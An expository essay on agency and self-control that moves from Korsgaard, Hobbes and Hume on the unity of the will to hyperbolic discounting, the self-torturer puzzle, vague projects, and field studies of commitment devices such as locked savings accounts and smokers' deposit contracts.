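Korsgaard's best-known example of a badly governed soul is Jeremy, a college student who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels restless, so he goes for a walk first. On the way, he sees a book with an enticing title in a shop and goes in to look at it. Before he finds it, he meets his friend Neil, who invites him to the bar next door, and he decides to have just one beer. While he is waiting for it, the noise gives him a headache, so he goes home. By then his head hurts too much for him to study. He has hardly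 had a walk, and he has not studied, looked at the book or drunk the beer.

The translator at least enjoys her dinners, but Jeremy drops each thing he starts before he gets any good out of it. Korsgaard concludes that he is "almost completely incapable of effective action".

Korsgaard says that someone who does whatever he is inclined to do, simply because he is inclined to do it, has a universal principle, which is to treat his inclinations as reasons. Smith likewise counts "I will do whatever my strongest desire is" as a universal law. This law applies on every possible occasion, and Jeremy never breaks it. He is therefore not a particularistic willer, although Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, uses him to illustrate where acting on every whim leads and equates that with particularistic willing. So Korsgaard's argument does not show that people who follow their strongest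 desire as a policy are not agents. It applies only to someone who lacks even that policy, and it is doubtful whether any adult is like that for long.

Korsgaard still thinks that Jeremy's principle is a bad one, because it fails to unify him. According to Garnett, the word "unity" changes its meaning here. In the argument against particularistic willing, a person is unified if she has some constitution or other, so that one part can speak for the whole. Jeremy is unified in this sense. When Korsgaard compares him with better people, she means a more demanding kind of unity, which depends on how good the constitution is. She needs a new argument to show that this second kind of unity is also part of what makes someone an agent.

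Garnett illustrates the mistake with two deliberately bad arguments. The first is that a house must have unity, so the architect Frank Gehry's house in Santa Monica is defective because he designed it to display disunity among its parts. The second is that a constitution must have unity, so republican constitutions are defective because they separate the powers of government. A house does need some kind of unity, or it would be a pile of bricks, but it does not need every kind. Perhaps there are unified and disunified agents, just as there are agile and clumsy ones.

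The more demanding kind of unity is also hard to define. Jeremy does not fail to take the means to his ends, because he gives up the end of studying as soon as he wants fresh air more. He lacks a firm commitment to any particular end, but the tyrannical man has one, and Korsgaard follows Plato in ranking the tyrannical man even lower. Korsgaard also appeals to unity over time, using Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who binds himself against his own later opinions. Garnett replies that even a perfectly just person might have to do this if she had good evidence that her character would decline.

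A just constitution doesn't prevent an evening like Jeremy's either. Garnett retells the story with better motives, so that each of Jeremy's decisions is reasonable, but he still comes home with nothing. In this version, the book is a rare edition that Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and he is in love with Neil. He leaves his desk to clear his head so that he can study better. He puts off studying because he may not get another chance to buy the book, then risks losing the book to avoid rebuffing Neil, and then falls ill.

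Garnett is right that one wasted evening proves little about a person, but the first Jeremy is worse off than the second. The second was unlucky, because on most evenings his projects will not collide. Tomorrow he will still want to pass the examination and will have a reason to make up the time. The first Jeremy's principle lets any new desire cancel whatever he has begun, so he finishes something only if his desires happen to stay the same for long enough, and he has no reason to keep them the same. This is a serious weakness in anyone who wants things that take months, but it doesn't mean he isn't an agent.

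### How can agents act badly?

If certain principles are constitutive of action, it seems that nobody can violate them and still be acting. Irrational and immoral actions would then be impossible, which they plainly are not. Korsgaard answers this objection, known as the problem of bad action, by comparing actions to houses. A house has to provide shelter, but one with a leaking roof is still a house, although a bad one. In the same way, a bad action is still an action, although a defective one, and it stops being an action only in the extreme case.

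Garnett replies that the answer works only if someone can conform to the principles to a greater or lesser degree, and that the argument against particularistic willing does not allow for this. Under that argument, a person either has a principle of choice or is a heap of impulses. Korsgaard therefore needs the more demanding kind of unity, which does come in degrees, to explain how people act badly.

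Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, objects that bad people may not be disunified, since they often reflect carefully on how to achieve their ends. Chappell thinks that highly effective wicked people are common in fiction but rare in life. Chappell's examples are Hitler, who did not get up until ten and slept in the afternoons, and Himmler, who liked designing uniforms, though Chappell admits in a footnote that Hitler may have been more effectual in the 1930s. Even if the generalisation were true, it would only describe how wicked people tend to be, but Korsgaard needs bad action to be defective by nature.

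G. A. Cohen pressed the point with the example of an ideal Mafioso, who lives by a code of strength and honour. He can resist his impulses and reflect on them as well as anyone, and he endorses his code. Korsgaard accepts that the code gives him real obligations, but thinks he would give it up if he reflected further, on the value of his own humanity. She says that how far he gets depends on "how much of the light of reflection is on". Pauer-Studer objects that the authority of morality cannot depend on how much a gangster reflects.

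Pauer-Studer's own solution distinguishes regulative rules, which guide people already engaged in a practice, from constitutive rules, which make the practice what it is. If a chess player moves a pawn crosswise by mistake, her opponent corrects her and they carry on, but if she keeps doing it, he will conclude that she has stopped playing chess. Pauer-Studer argues that the categorical imperative is constitutive of the practice of morality, but not of agency. Someone who tells a lie breaks a rule of that practice but still takes part in it. If he rejects the practice altogether, as the Mafioso may, he puts his identity as a *moral* agent at risk, but he is still an agent.

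This allows for bad action, but it requires giving up the claim that anyone who acts is thereby committed to morality, which Pauer-Studer willingly does. She can only give people reasons to accept morality, such as that they would otherwise be subject to other people's arbitrary wills. Her approach would also fit Jeremy's case. Keeping to what one has begun may be part of what it is to carry out a project, just as trying to checkmate is part of playing chess, but people can act without carrying out projects.

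### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised a different objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without aiming to constitute himself as one. Enoch imagines a sceptic who is happy to be a "shmagent" instead, someone very like an agent but without that aim. If someone moves chess pieces to make pretty patterns, we can tell him he is not playing chess, but this gives him no reason to try for checkmate unless he already has a reason to play chess. The sceptic likewise wants to know what reason he has to be an agent.

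The usual reply is that nobody can decline to be an agent the way one can decline to play a game. Korsgaard says that "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action". Luca Ferrero developed this reply in 2009, arguing that anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating, and so already exercising agency. Enoch answered in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that we may be unable to leave a game and still have no reason to play it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every afternoon might have no reason to care who wins.

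The reply seems strongest for the least demanding kind of agency. Someone who asks why he should be an agent is looking for a reason, so he already seems to be choosing on some basis. But Jeremy also chooses on some basis. He could ask why he should become more unified without already being so, and the fact that he cannot stop acting would not give him a reason to.

### Hobbes on the will

Philosophers who think that a person's desires are enough to make her an agent can avoid many of these problems. Thomas Hobbes gave a bold version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). He says that when we think about whether to do something, desires, aversions, hopes and fears follow one another in our minds until we either do it or give up the idea. He calls this whole series deliberation, and he defines the will as the last appetite or aversion in it, the one that leads directly to acting or not acting.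 Hobbes concludes that animals also deliberate and have wills.

Medieval philosophers commonly defined the will as rational appetite. Hobbes objected that, if it were, no voluntary act could be against reason. His objection is essentially the problem of bad action, raised more than three centuries before Korsgaard's book. Hobbes's own account avoids the problem because it counts a foolish last appetite as a will just as much as a wise one.

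A Hobbesian agent can think before acting. Considering an action's consequences can arouse new hopes and fears. The translator may remember her deadline as she puts on her coat, and fear of missing it may be the last appetite in her deliberation. No further part of her has to approve the result. This at least partly answers Korsgaard's question about how actions differ from twitches, because a twitch does not result from deliberation.

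Hobbes has more trouble with the unwilling addict. If the craving is the addict's last desire before acting, it is his will, and Hobbes can add only that the addict also had an aversion to the drug that the craving overcame. The same could be true of the wanton. We need Frankfurt's desires about desires to distinguish the two. But these are still desires, so a follower of Hobbes could accept them without adding a ruling part of the soul.

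### Hume's calm passions

David Hume explained how someone moved only by desires could live a steady life. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, so philosophers and ordinary people are mistaken when they talk of a combat between passion and reason. The real difference they have noticed is between two sorts of passion. Violent passions, such as a burst of anger at an insult, greatly disturb the mind. Calm passions, such as love of life, kindness to children and a general desire for what is good, disturb it so little that people mistake them for reason.

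Hume warns against confusing calm passions with weak ones, since a passion can feel calm and still move us strongly. Once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually stops causing noticeable agitation. A father may get up at six every morning for years to make breakfast for his children without feeling any surge of love. For Hume, what people call strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. Someone whose calm passions were also her strongest could follow her strongest desire at every moment and still bring up a family or translate a novel. Jeremy's trouble would then be that his desires keep changing, not that he follows them.

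This account also fits much of everyday life better than Korsgaard's does. A commenter on Smith's post describes correcting a misspelling while editing a paper. He changes the word without thinking about future misspellings, or even about his own desire to be rid of this one. He also asks why a person could not be a collection of impulses, perhaps together with some other things. Such a person might be fickle or complicated, but he would still be a person. Korsgaard could fairly ask what makes the collection *one* person. The commenter could answer that a person's desires, beliefs and memories affect one another in ways that they do not affect anyone else's.

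Korsgaard considers whether Hume might have a constitutional model, in which passion sets our ends and reason finds the means. She argues that he does not, because he has no principle requiring us to *take* the means to our ends, and so nothing to combine the two functions in a single system. Hume could reply that people who want something usually come to want the means to it, without needing such a principle. When they don't, they are behaving foolishly, but it would go too far to say that they are not behaving as agents.

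Hume's account is less comforting to someone whose desires are not steady. He observes that the same good arouses a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is far off. This can explain why the translator goes out. Her desire to finish her novel has lasted for months, but it is calm, and on the evenings that matter it is not strong enough. Hume can also allow that a plan or other standing commitment might help her, but only if it changes the strength of her passions or gives her a new one, such as a dislike of breaking her word.

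### Desire in a Kantian account

Even philosophers who broadly agree with Korsgaard have wondered whether she gives desires too small a role. She describes a reflective person as "backing up" from an impulse until it no longer dominates her, and then asking whether it gives her a reason to act. In *The Kantian's Desire*, Pendlebury (2025) discusses critics who think that this makes desires into alien forces. They ask why a desire that has nothing to do with reason should matter when we reason about what to do. Many of these critics prefer a view that Pendlebury calls transformativism, on which a rational being's desires already express her reason, much like judgements about what there is reason to do but with feelings attached.

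Pendlebury finds a third position in Kant. Desires can come from outside reason and still matter to it, because every rational being with needs already has her own happiness as an end. Kant understands happiness, roughly, as the satisfaction of a person's inclinations as a system. It must be possible to satisfy them together, and they must suit her whole life, including her future. Pendlebury calls happiness a "big end with little ends in it". An inclination merits consideration because it is a candidate for inclusion in that end, though she may reject it because it doesn't meet these conditions or because she favors a competing inclination.

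On this reading, the moral law is a further limit on which ends a person may include in her life. A bad agent organises her inclinations into a life but ignores this limit. Pendlebury says that she exercises her will incompletely, but she still exercises it, which explains how she can act.

Korsgaard cannot simply adopt this account, because she has two reasons for denying that happiness is a necessary end of the will. She thinks the will's principles must follow from what it is to determine one's own actions, and that someone can determine her own actions without trying to satisfy as many of her desires as possible. She also thinks a will with a built-in end would not be free, since freedom includes the freedom to choose one's ends. In her account, then, only the will's principles for selecting ends could give desires any weight, and Pendlebury doubts that those principles refer to desires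 at all.

Kant's view gives a simpler explanation of what is wrong with Jeremy than Korsgaard's does. Jeremy considers each desire on its own and never asks whether he can satisfy it along with the others, or how it fits into the rest of his life. If his own happiness is one of his ends, he is failing by a standard he already accepts. This explanation works only if he has that end. Kant thinks all human beings have it by nature, but a thoroughgoing wanton would say that he wants the beer and has no opinion about his life as a whole.

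## How can choices that each look best defeat the agent's own plans?

Economists and psychologists have put Hume's point about near and distant goods into formulas. These show how someone can drop a plan without ever acting against her judgement, because each choice looks best to her when she makes it. Even someone whose preferences never change can accept a long series of small trades, each of which looks best at the time, and end up with an outcome she would never have chosen.

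### How delay can reverse a ranking

Discounting a future reward means giving it less weight now because it is delayed. In exponential discounting, each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. A reward worth A when it arrives has a present value of V = A × d^D, where D is the delay in days and d is a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.8, a reward of 100 is worth 80 one day before it arrives and 64 two days before.

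Hyperbolic discounting follows a different formula, V = A/(1 + kD), where k measures how sharply the person discounts. If k is 1 per day, a reward of 100 is worth 50 when it is one day away and 33.3 when it is two days away. The curve is steep close to the present and almost flat further out, so the first day of delay removes half of the value, but the eleventh removes only a twelfth of what is left.

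Suppose an evening out is worth 50 to the translator when it comes. If she stays in, she gets a finished chapter worth 100 two days later. The table compares the two options as the evening approaches, using k = 1 for the hyperbolic values and d = 0.8 for the exponential ones.

| Time before the evening | Evening out (hyperbolic) | Chapter (hyperbolic) | Evening out (exponential) | Chapter (exponential) |
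|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| One day | 25 | 25 | 40 | 51.2 |
| None | 50 | 33.3 | 50 | 64 |

Under hyperbolic discounting, she prefers the chapter when the evening is ten days away, is indifferent the day before, and prefers to go out when the evening comes. This is a preference reversal, a change in the ranking of two options that happens only because one of them is getting closer in time.

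Exponential discounting never has this effect. The translator compares 50 × d^D with 100 × d^(D+2), and dividing both by d^D leaves 50 and 100 × d². The delay D drops out, so her ranking is the same whenever she makes the comparison. That ranking can still favour going out. If d is 0.6, the chapter is worth 36 on the evening itself, against 50 for going out, so she prefers going out even when the evening is ten days away. An exponential discounter can be so impatient that she never translates a page, but she won't plan to work and then change her mind merely because the evening has arrived.

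Hyperbolic discounters don't always reverse their rankings either. In this example, the translator would stick with the chapter if k were below 0.5. With k at 0.6, her ranking would change about eight hours before dinner, which fits someone who at breakfast still wants to work. The formula doesn't cover her regret at midnight, since the dinner is over by then. It does explain why she intends to work next week, since those dinners are still far enough away that she prefers the chapters.

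### Strotz on plans that last

The economist R. H. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which kind of discounting allows people to keep to their plans. He imagined someone who divides a fixed stock of goods over a period of time and is free to revise the division later. Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a date extra weight. If a man looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the date matters to him equally however far off it is. If he cares about it more as it gets closer, this change can upset his plans.

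The best spending plan makes the last unit spent at each date equally valuable after discounting. Otherwise, moving a unit from one date to another would improve the plan. Suppose a traveller has $770 for three days, and the satisfaction she gets from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she is already spending that day. Her best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights she gives the three days. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, those weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so she plans to spend $420, $210 and $140. On the second morning she has $350 left, but the remaining days now have weights of 1 and 1/2. She therefore spends about $233 instead of $210, leaving $117 for the last day instead of $140.

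If her weights had been 1, 1/2 and 1/4, as in exponential discounting, she would have planned to spend $440, $220 and $110. On the second morning, she would have divided the remaining $330 into $220 and $110, as planned.

Strotz proved that when the weight people give a date depends on its distance from the present, they will always confirm their earlier plans only if that weight falls by a constant proportion with each unit of delay. As time passes and the remaining dates come closer, their weights then all grow by the same factor. Their relative importance stays the same, and so does the best way of dividing what is left. Strotz called this pattern, known as exponential discounting, the "harmony case".

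The theorem doesn't show that exponential discounters are wise or that everyone else is irrational. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person struggling with herself over time, as long as she takes the struggle into account when she plans. Harmony also doesn't require a worthwhile end, since the translator with d at 0.6 consistently plans to go out every night.

### Evidence from people

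Strotz supposed that most people start life overvaluing whatever is near, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. His evidence was casual. The United States Army gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which appealed to people who wanted to join the army but not to start serving immediately. Car dealers offered credit with nothing to pay for two months. He also blamed inconsistent planning for poorer Americans' free spending on payday, although the writers he cited attributed it to anxiety about low and irregular incomes.

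In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want after a delay instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These imply annual discount rates of about 345, 120 and 19 per cent, whereas an exponential discounter would use the same rate for every delay.

Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein tested for reversals directly in 1995. They had people choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied how long they would wait for both. As the delays grew shorter, 34 of the 36 subjects switched from the larger reward to the smaller. This matches the translator's pattern, although the experiment did not follow people as a particular evening approached and ask them again when it arrived.

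Researchers dispute whether hyperbolic discounting explains such results. Daniel Read argued in 2001 that people discount more over a period when they consider it in pieces than when they consider it whole. That would produce lower yearly discount rates for long delays, as in Thaler's study, even if people were no more impatient about the near future than about the distant one. In three experiments, Read found strong evidence of this effect and no evidence that impatience declined with distance. The effect fits less easily with reversals that occur as both rewards draw nearer, but those could have other causes, such as doubts about whether a promised reward will arrive. It seems safe to say that many people reverse their preferences in the way the hyperbolic curve predicts, but much less safe to say that the curve describes how they value time.

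### Foreseeing the reversal

A naive agent doesn't foresee that her ranking will change. In January, the naive translator signs a contract for delivery in June, because the spring evenings are still far away and she would rather spend them working. Each time she goes out, she sincerely expects to stay in next week. Strotz calls such people "spendthrifts" and mentions the familiar promise that "the next one is the last one".

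A sophisticated agent knows what she will prefer when the time comes. Strotz thought she could respond in two ways. She could precommit, by removing or penalising the option that will tempt her. Or she could reject every plan she knows she won't carry out and choose the best of the rest, which he called "consistent planning". A sophisticated translator who can't precommit might turn down the novel, and so at least avoid spending an advance for a book she will never deliver.

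Foreseeing temptation can lead an agent to give up an option she prefers. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone starting a coffee break who would most like to watch one TV episode and then work. Her second choice is to watch none, and her last is to watch two. But after the first episode she will prefer two to one, and one to none. After the second, she will return to her original ranking. If she foresees this and always acts on her current preference, she can't count on stopping after one, so she watches none. This keeps her from watching two, but at all three times she would rather have watched one than none. It is a further question whether she could rationally resolve to stop after one and then do so.

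Neither the naive nor the sophisticated agent has to be acting against her own judgement. Johanna Thoma points to evidence that tempted people often change their minds about what is best, rather than just feeling a stronger pull. If the translator's judgement changes in this way, telling her to follow it won't help.

Decision theorists usually model an agent like the translator as a series of separate agents, one for each moment of choice. According to Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, self-control then resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. Gold compares it to experiments in which players can pay into a common fund. If there are ten players and the experimenter triples the fund and divides it equally, someone who pays in a pound gets back only 30 pence, though the group as a whole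 gets three pounds. Similarly, only the translator's seven o'clock self misses dinner, while most of the benefit goes to her later selves, so each self would like the others to do the work.

Gold objects that this model leaves out the person who lives through all these moments and can ask what she should do over time. The objection seems fair. The model captures how an evening looks to someone who asks only what to do now, but people can also ask what to do over time, as the translator does every morning.

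### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes someone who gets into trouble without any change in what he wants. He agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting for $10,000. He may never turn it back. He cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next, but he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. He knows this in advance, because he may experiment with the dial at the start of each week before it returns to its previous position.

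This week's step seems well worth taking, since he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. The same will be true next week. If he always reasons like this, he will end up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give back the money to return to 0. His preferences run in a circle. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he prefers the first to the last. (Rankings like this are also the usual targets of money pumps.)

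Quinn thought that most of us are like the self-torturer in some way. For example, we like to eat but also care about our appearance, and no single dessert makes a visible difference.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer with a man who faces the same offers but has amnesia. At each step, he forgets the earlier offers, believes his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems to do nothing irrational in taking the money every time, even though he too ends in agony. The self-torturer does seem irrational if he accepts every offer. Since the two men get identical offers, the difference must come from what the self-torturer knows about the series.

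### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the problem to what they call vague projects, which are not complete at any definite moment. Their main example is writing a book, which takes many small actions, any one of which the writer could skip and still finish. At many of those moments she would rather do something else, since a few minutes' work is so unlikely to matter. But if she acted on that preference every time, she would never finish the book.

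They imagine an author reading the newspaper on her porch one Sunday. At four o'clock she thinks about reading one more article, but goes back to work for the sake of her book. After finishing the book, she realises that reading the article would have made no difference. She is unlikely to regret having gone back to work, and her lack of regret is not irrational.

They contrast this with buying milk on the way home, where one may pass seven shops that sell it. One doesn't have to stop at any particular shop at the outset, but anyone who has passed six must stop at the seventh. Because her project is vague, the author never reaches a moment when she must type or lose the book, so she can fail to write it even though she never had to act at any particular moment.

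Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of action can be irrational even if none of the actions in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". On their view, a vague project requires the agent to do enough over the whole period to carry it out. It also permits her, at many particular moments, to work on it even when something else would be better if she considered that moment alone. These permissions have limits, so an author may not, for example, stay at her desk while someone she loves is in a burning building.

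The self-torturer has two such projects, to make a reasonable amount of money and to lead a life relatively free of pain. The first requires him to turn the dial some of the time, and the second to stop before the pain becomes too great. He can stop at any point that leaves him with enough money and an acceptable level of pain, and there need not be a best one. If someone offered him a single step with no prospect of more, his project of avoiding pain would give him no reason to refuse. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is an advantage of their view that it treats the single offer and the series differently.

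The translator's book is a vague project as long as nobody minds exactly when she finishes. If the publisher set a strict deadline 150 working evenings away, and she could manage no more than two pages an evening, she would need every evening, and going out tonight would keep her from finishing in time. Without a deadline, she can truthfully say each time that tonight's dinner won't stop her from finishing.

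### Is one of the steps a mistake?

One objection is that if we can add up the value of the steps, at least one of them must be a bad bargain, even if it doesn't feel like one. If the pain of 1,000 steps outweighs $10 million, the pain of one step outweighs $10,000 on average. *Paradox Lost*, a book on philosophical puzzles, raises this objection in its chapter *The Self-Torturer*, arguing that pain can increase without our noticing and that an undetectable harm can outweigh a detectable benefit.

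Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested that the self-torturer could find evidence of such hidden differences by trying the settings many times in different orders and describing what he felt. If he called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time, he would have a reason to expect more pain at the higher setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe it on other occasions.

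Tenenbaum and Raffman also offer a case with no hidden differences. Suppose that every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. A smoker faces the same choice each time, so if her preferences are stable, orthodox theory seems to imply that she should smoke either every cigarette or none. They think that she could sensibly smoke a few and then stop. A defender of the orthodox view might answer that if a lifetime of these risks is not worth the pleasure, a single one isn't either, and that we merely find it hard to take so small a risk seriously. This answer is respectable, but it would also rule out many small risks that most people find reasonable.

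In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but if that were always true, five grains would be a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the principle fails somewhere, though we cannot say where. Elson's example is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. The shepherd reasons that one stone fewer would still leave a cairn, so he can always put off starting, and by nightfall he has built nothing.

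In Elson's precise version, a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units to the shepherd. Moving each stone takes half an hour, during which he misses a television programme worth 4 units. With ten hours until dark, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, for a net gain of 140 units. He will do this if he always chooses the most valuable option, because after two and a half hours any further delay would leave too little time to finish the cairn. Elson thinks the ordinary case is the same, except that we cannot identify the point at which he must start.

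The self-torturer wants less pain at every level, so he isn't looking for something like the point at which a heap stops being a heap. But Elson argues that the claim "this increase in pain is worth the money" must also become false at some setting. In his illustration, the value of the money rises by 5 units per setting, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. On those figures, the eleventh step is the first that adds more badness than value, and by the sixteenth setting the self-torturer is worse off than when he started. In between, he has gone too far but still has no reason to want to return to 0.

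*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether even writing a book is vague in the way Tenenbaum and Raffman need. An author may want a better book, and want it sooner, without aiming at a vague standard of "good enough". Each wasted evening would then do a little harm that she could weigh against the pleasure of going out. This seems true of much of what the translator loses by going out to dinner, since each dinner delays the book by a day.

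Elson's account seems better wherever an agent's gains and losses can be added up. But it does little to help the self-torturer decide when to stop. If he can't tell which step is the first bad one, asking each week whether the next step is worth taking won't warn him in time. He has to consider where the series is going, as Tenenbaum and Raffman say, and stop somewhere acceptable even though the next step looks no worse than the last.

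### Does he need a plan?

The most common advice to the self-torturer is to choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it. Suppose he picks setting 25 and, when he gets there, wants to go on to 26. Bratman thinks he should consider that if he abandons this decision, he will have little reason to expect to keep another, so he will probably continue to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too pessimistic. They think a rational person, knowing that the last setting is unacceptable, could go on to 26 and stop there, richer and in no noticeably greater pain. They compare him to someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing would never make the difference, but people usually stop in time without having fixed the moment in advance. White (2017) considers both the appeal to plans and Tenenbaum and Raffman's alternative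 incomplete.

Which advice is better may depend on the person. Someone who reliably gets back to the memo can do without a fixed stopping point. The translator has gone out every evening so far, each time expecting to stay in the next evening, so if she makes an exception this Tuesday, she has good evidence that she will make another on Wednesday.

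## How do people keep to an end when the present desire is stronger?

The translator's record suggests that next Wednesday will go badly, but it also helps her prepare. At breakfast, when she still wants to work, she knows what she will want at seven. She can use the morning to make dinner impossible or expensive, or to go somewhere invitations won't reach her. She can also leave the evening as it is and change what she focuses on, or what she sees herself as choosing. These are all forms of restraint, meaning anything an agent does, beforehand or at the time, to keep a present desire from determining what she does.

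### Ulysses and the ropes

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He does, and they obey. The crew aren't tempted because they can't hear the song, while Ulysses feels the full temptation but can't act on it.

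The social theorist Jon Elster gave the standard analysis of this kind of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He says people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. He also requires that the first decision set off some process in the outside world, so merely making up one's mind doesn't count. The first decision must do more than add new options to the old ones, and it must be easier to carry out than the later decision would have been without it.

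Suppose the translator books a month in a cottage ten miles from the nearest restaurant. She can easily do this ten days ahead, when she still prefers working on her chapters to going out for dinner, but she would never do it at seven o'clock on the evening of a dinner.

Elster thought that someone who binds himself in advance is imperfectly rational, because he achieves indirectly what a fully rational person would do directly. This seems unfair to Ulysses, who had good reason to think that nobody could resist the Sirens by will alone. Precommitment doesn't require much reflection. Levy (2011), in *Resisting ‘Weakness of the Will’*, describes pigeons that cannot resist a small reward when it is available, though they would get a larger one by waiting. They can learn to peck a button beforehand that takes the small reward away.

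The main drawback of binding yourself in advance is that the restriction holds just as firmly when you have a good reason to lift it. For example, the translator would be in the wrong place at the cottage if their father fell ill.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would choose to lock up their own savings. They worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. The bank offered 710 of them, picked at random, an account that locked their deposits until a date or an amount of their choosing. Clients could withdraw money early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, with documents to prove it. 202 people opened the account, even though it paid the same interest as an ordinary one and differed only in the lock.

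A year later, savings among clients offered the locked account had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group that the bank had left alone. The difference was about 80 per cent of their starting savings, and the average included people who had turned the account down. But half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who had locked their money until it reached a set amount reached that amount within the year. The bank had also visited a third group to encourage saving, without offering the lock. Compared with this group, clients offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all, but their average gain was small enough to be due to chance.

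Before the offer, the researchers had asked everyone to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different dates. Women who were impatient about the near future but patient about the distant future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. This fits Strotz's account of sophisticated planners, who foresee that their rankings will change. The researchers found no clear effect for men. Some clients may also have wanted to protect their money from their relatives rather than from themselves.

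### Side bets

A side bet leaves the tempting option open but adds a penalty for choosing it. Someone who tells all her friends she will run a marathon will be embarrassed if she pulls out.

A penalty for giving in must be large enough to outweigh the temptation. At seven o'clock the translator values dinner at 50 and the chapter at 33.3, so a fine that she pays at the restaurant door must exceed 16.7 to keep her at home. If the fine is due two days later, she discounts it to a third of its size, as she does the chapter, so it must exceed 50.

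A fine that is too small to change her choice leaves her worse off than no fine. Suppose she underestimates her impatience and thinks her k is 0.8 when it is 1. She expects to value the chapter at 38.5 when the evening comes, so she thinks a fine of 12, which lowers the value of dinner to 38, will be enough. But that evening she values the chapter at only 33.3, so she goes to dinner anyway and ends up 12 worse off than she would have been without the fine.

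Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a side bet with 2,000 smokers, also in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them a contract to deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back; if they failed, it went to charity. Only 83 people signed. By the end, they had staked an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

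The researchers gave everyone they could find a surprise test after a year, when no money depended on the result. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points likelier to pass than those in the control group, depending on the assumptions about people who did not take it. This is a substantial effect, since only about 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed. However, 66 per cent of the people who signed failed the test at six months and lost their deposits. It is also unclear that the money did the work. Most of the signers had weekly visits from a deposit collector, and J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises such trials, points out that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits. (Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online, as the paper discloses.)

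John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied people who stake money on keeping to a plan and lose it. She followed 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines, where a bank offered half of them an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two. Clients chose their own penalty for falling behind, usually 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, compared with 148 pesos from an account that only locked withdrawals. But 55 per cent of the people who took up the account defaulted and paid the penalty.

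More than half of the defaulters stopped right after opening the account, and most of the other clients completed their plans. If illness or lost wages had caused the defaults, more people would probably have stopped partway. John thinks many clients had chosen penalties too small to keep them to their plans, like the translator's fine of 12. Her survey gives this some support. Among people with similarly changeable preferences, those more aware of their temptations were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

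John also compares how often people kept to commitments in earlier studies. The table gives some of her figures alongside her own result.

| Commitment | Share who took it up | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a date or amount | 28% | 50% made any deposit after the first |
| Instalments with a self-chosen penalty | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Smokers' deposit contract | 11% | 34% passed the test at six months |
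| Pledge not to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% kept it |
| Commercial bets on one's own weight loss | Only people who bet took part | 20% won |

John notes that someone who breaks a commitment has not necessarily lost by making it. Several of the smokers who failed the test said they had cut down. But a saver who paid a day's wages for an account she never used clearly lost.

### The deadline study

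For two decades, the best-known experiment on precommitment was about deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that people set themselves deadlines with penalties to avoid procrastinating, and that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else worked better still. In their proofreading experiment, 60 people had three weeks to correct three documents. Those with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with a single deadline at the end.

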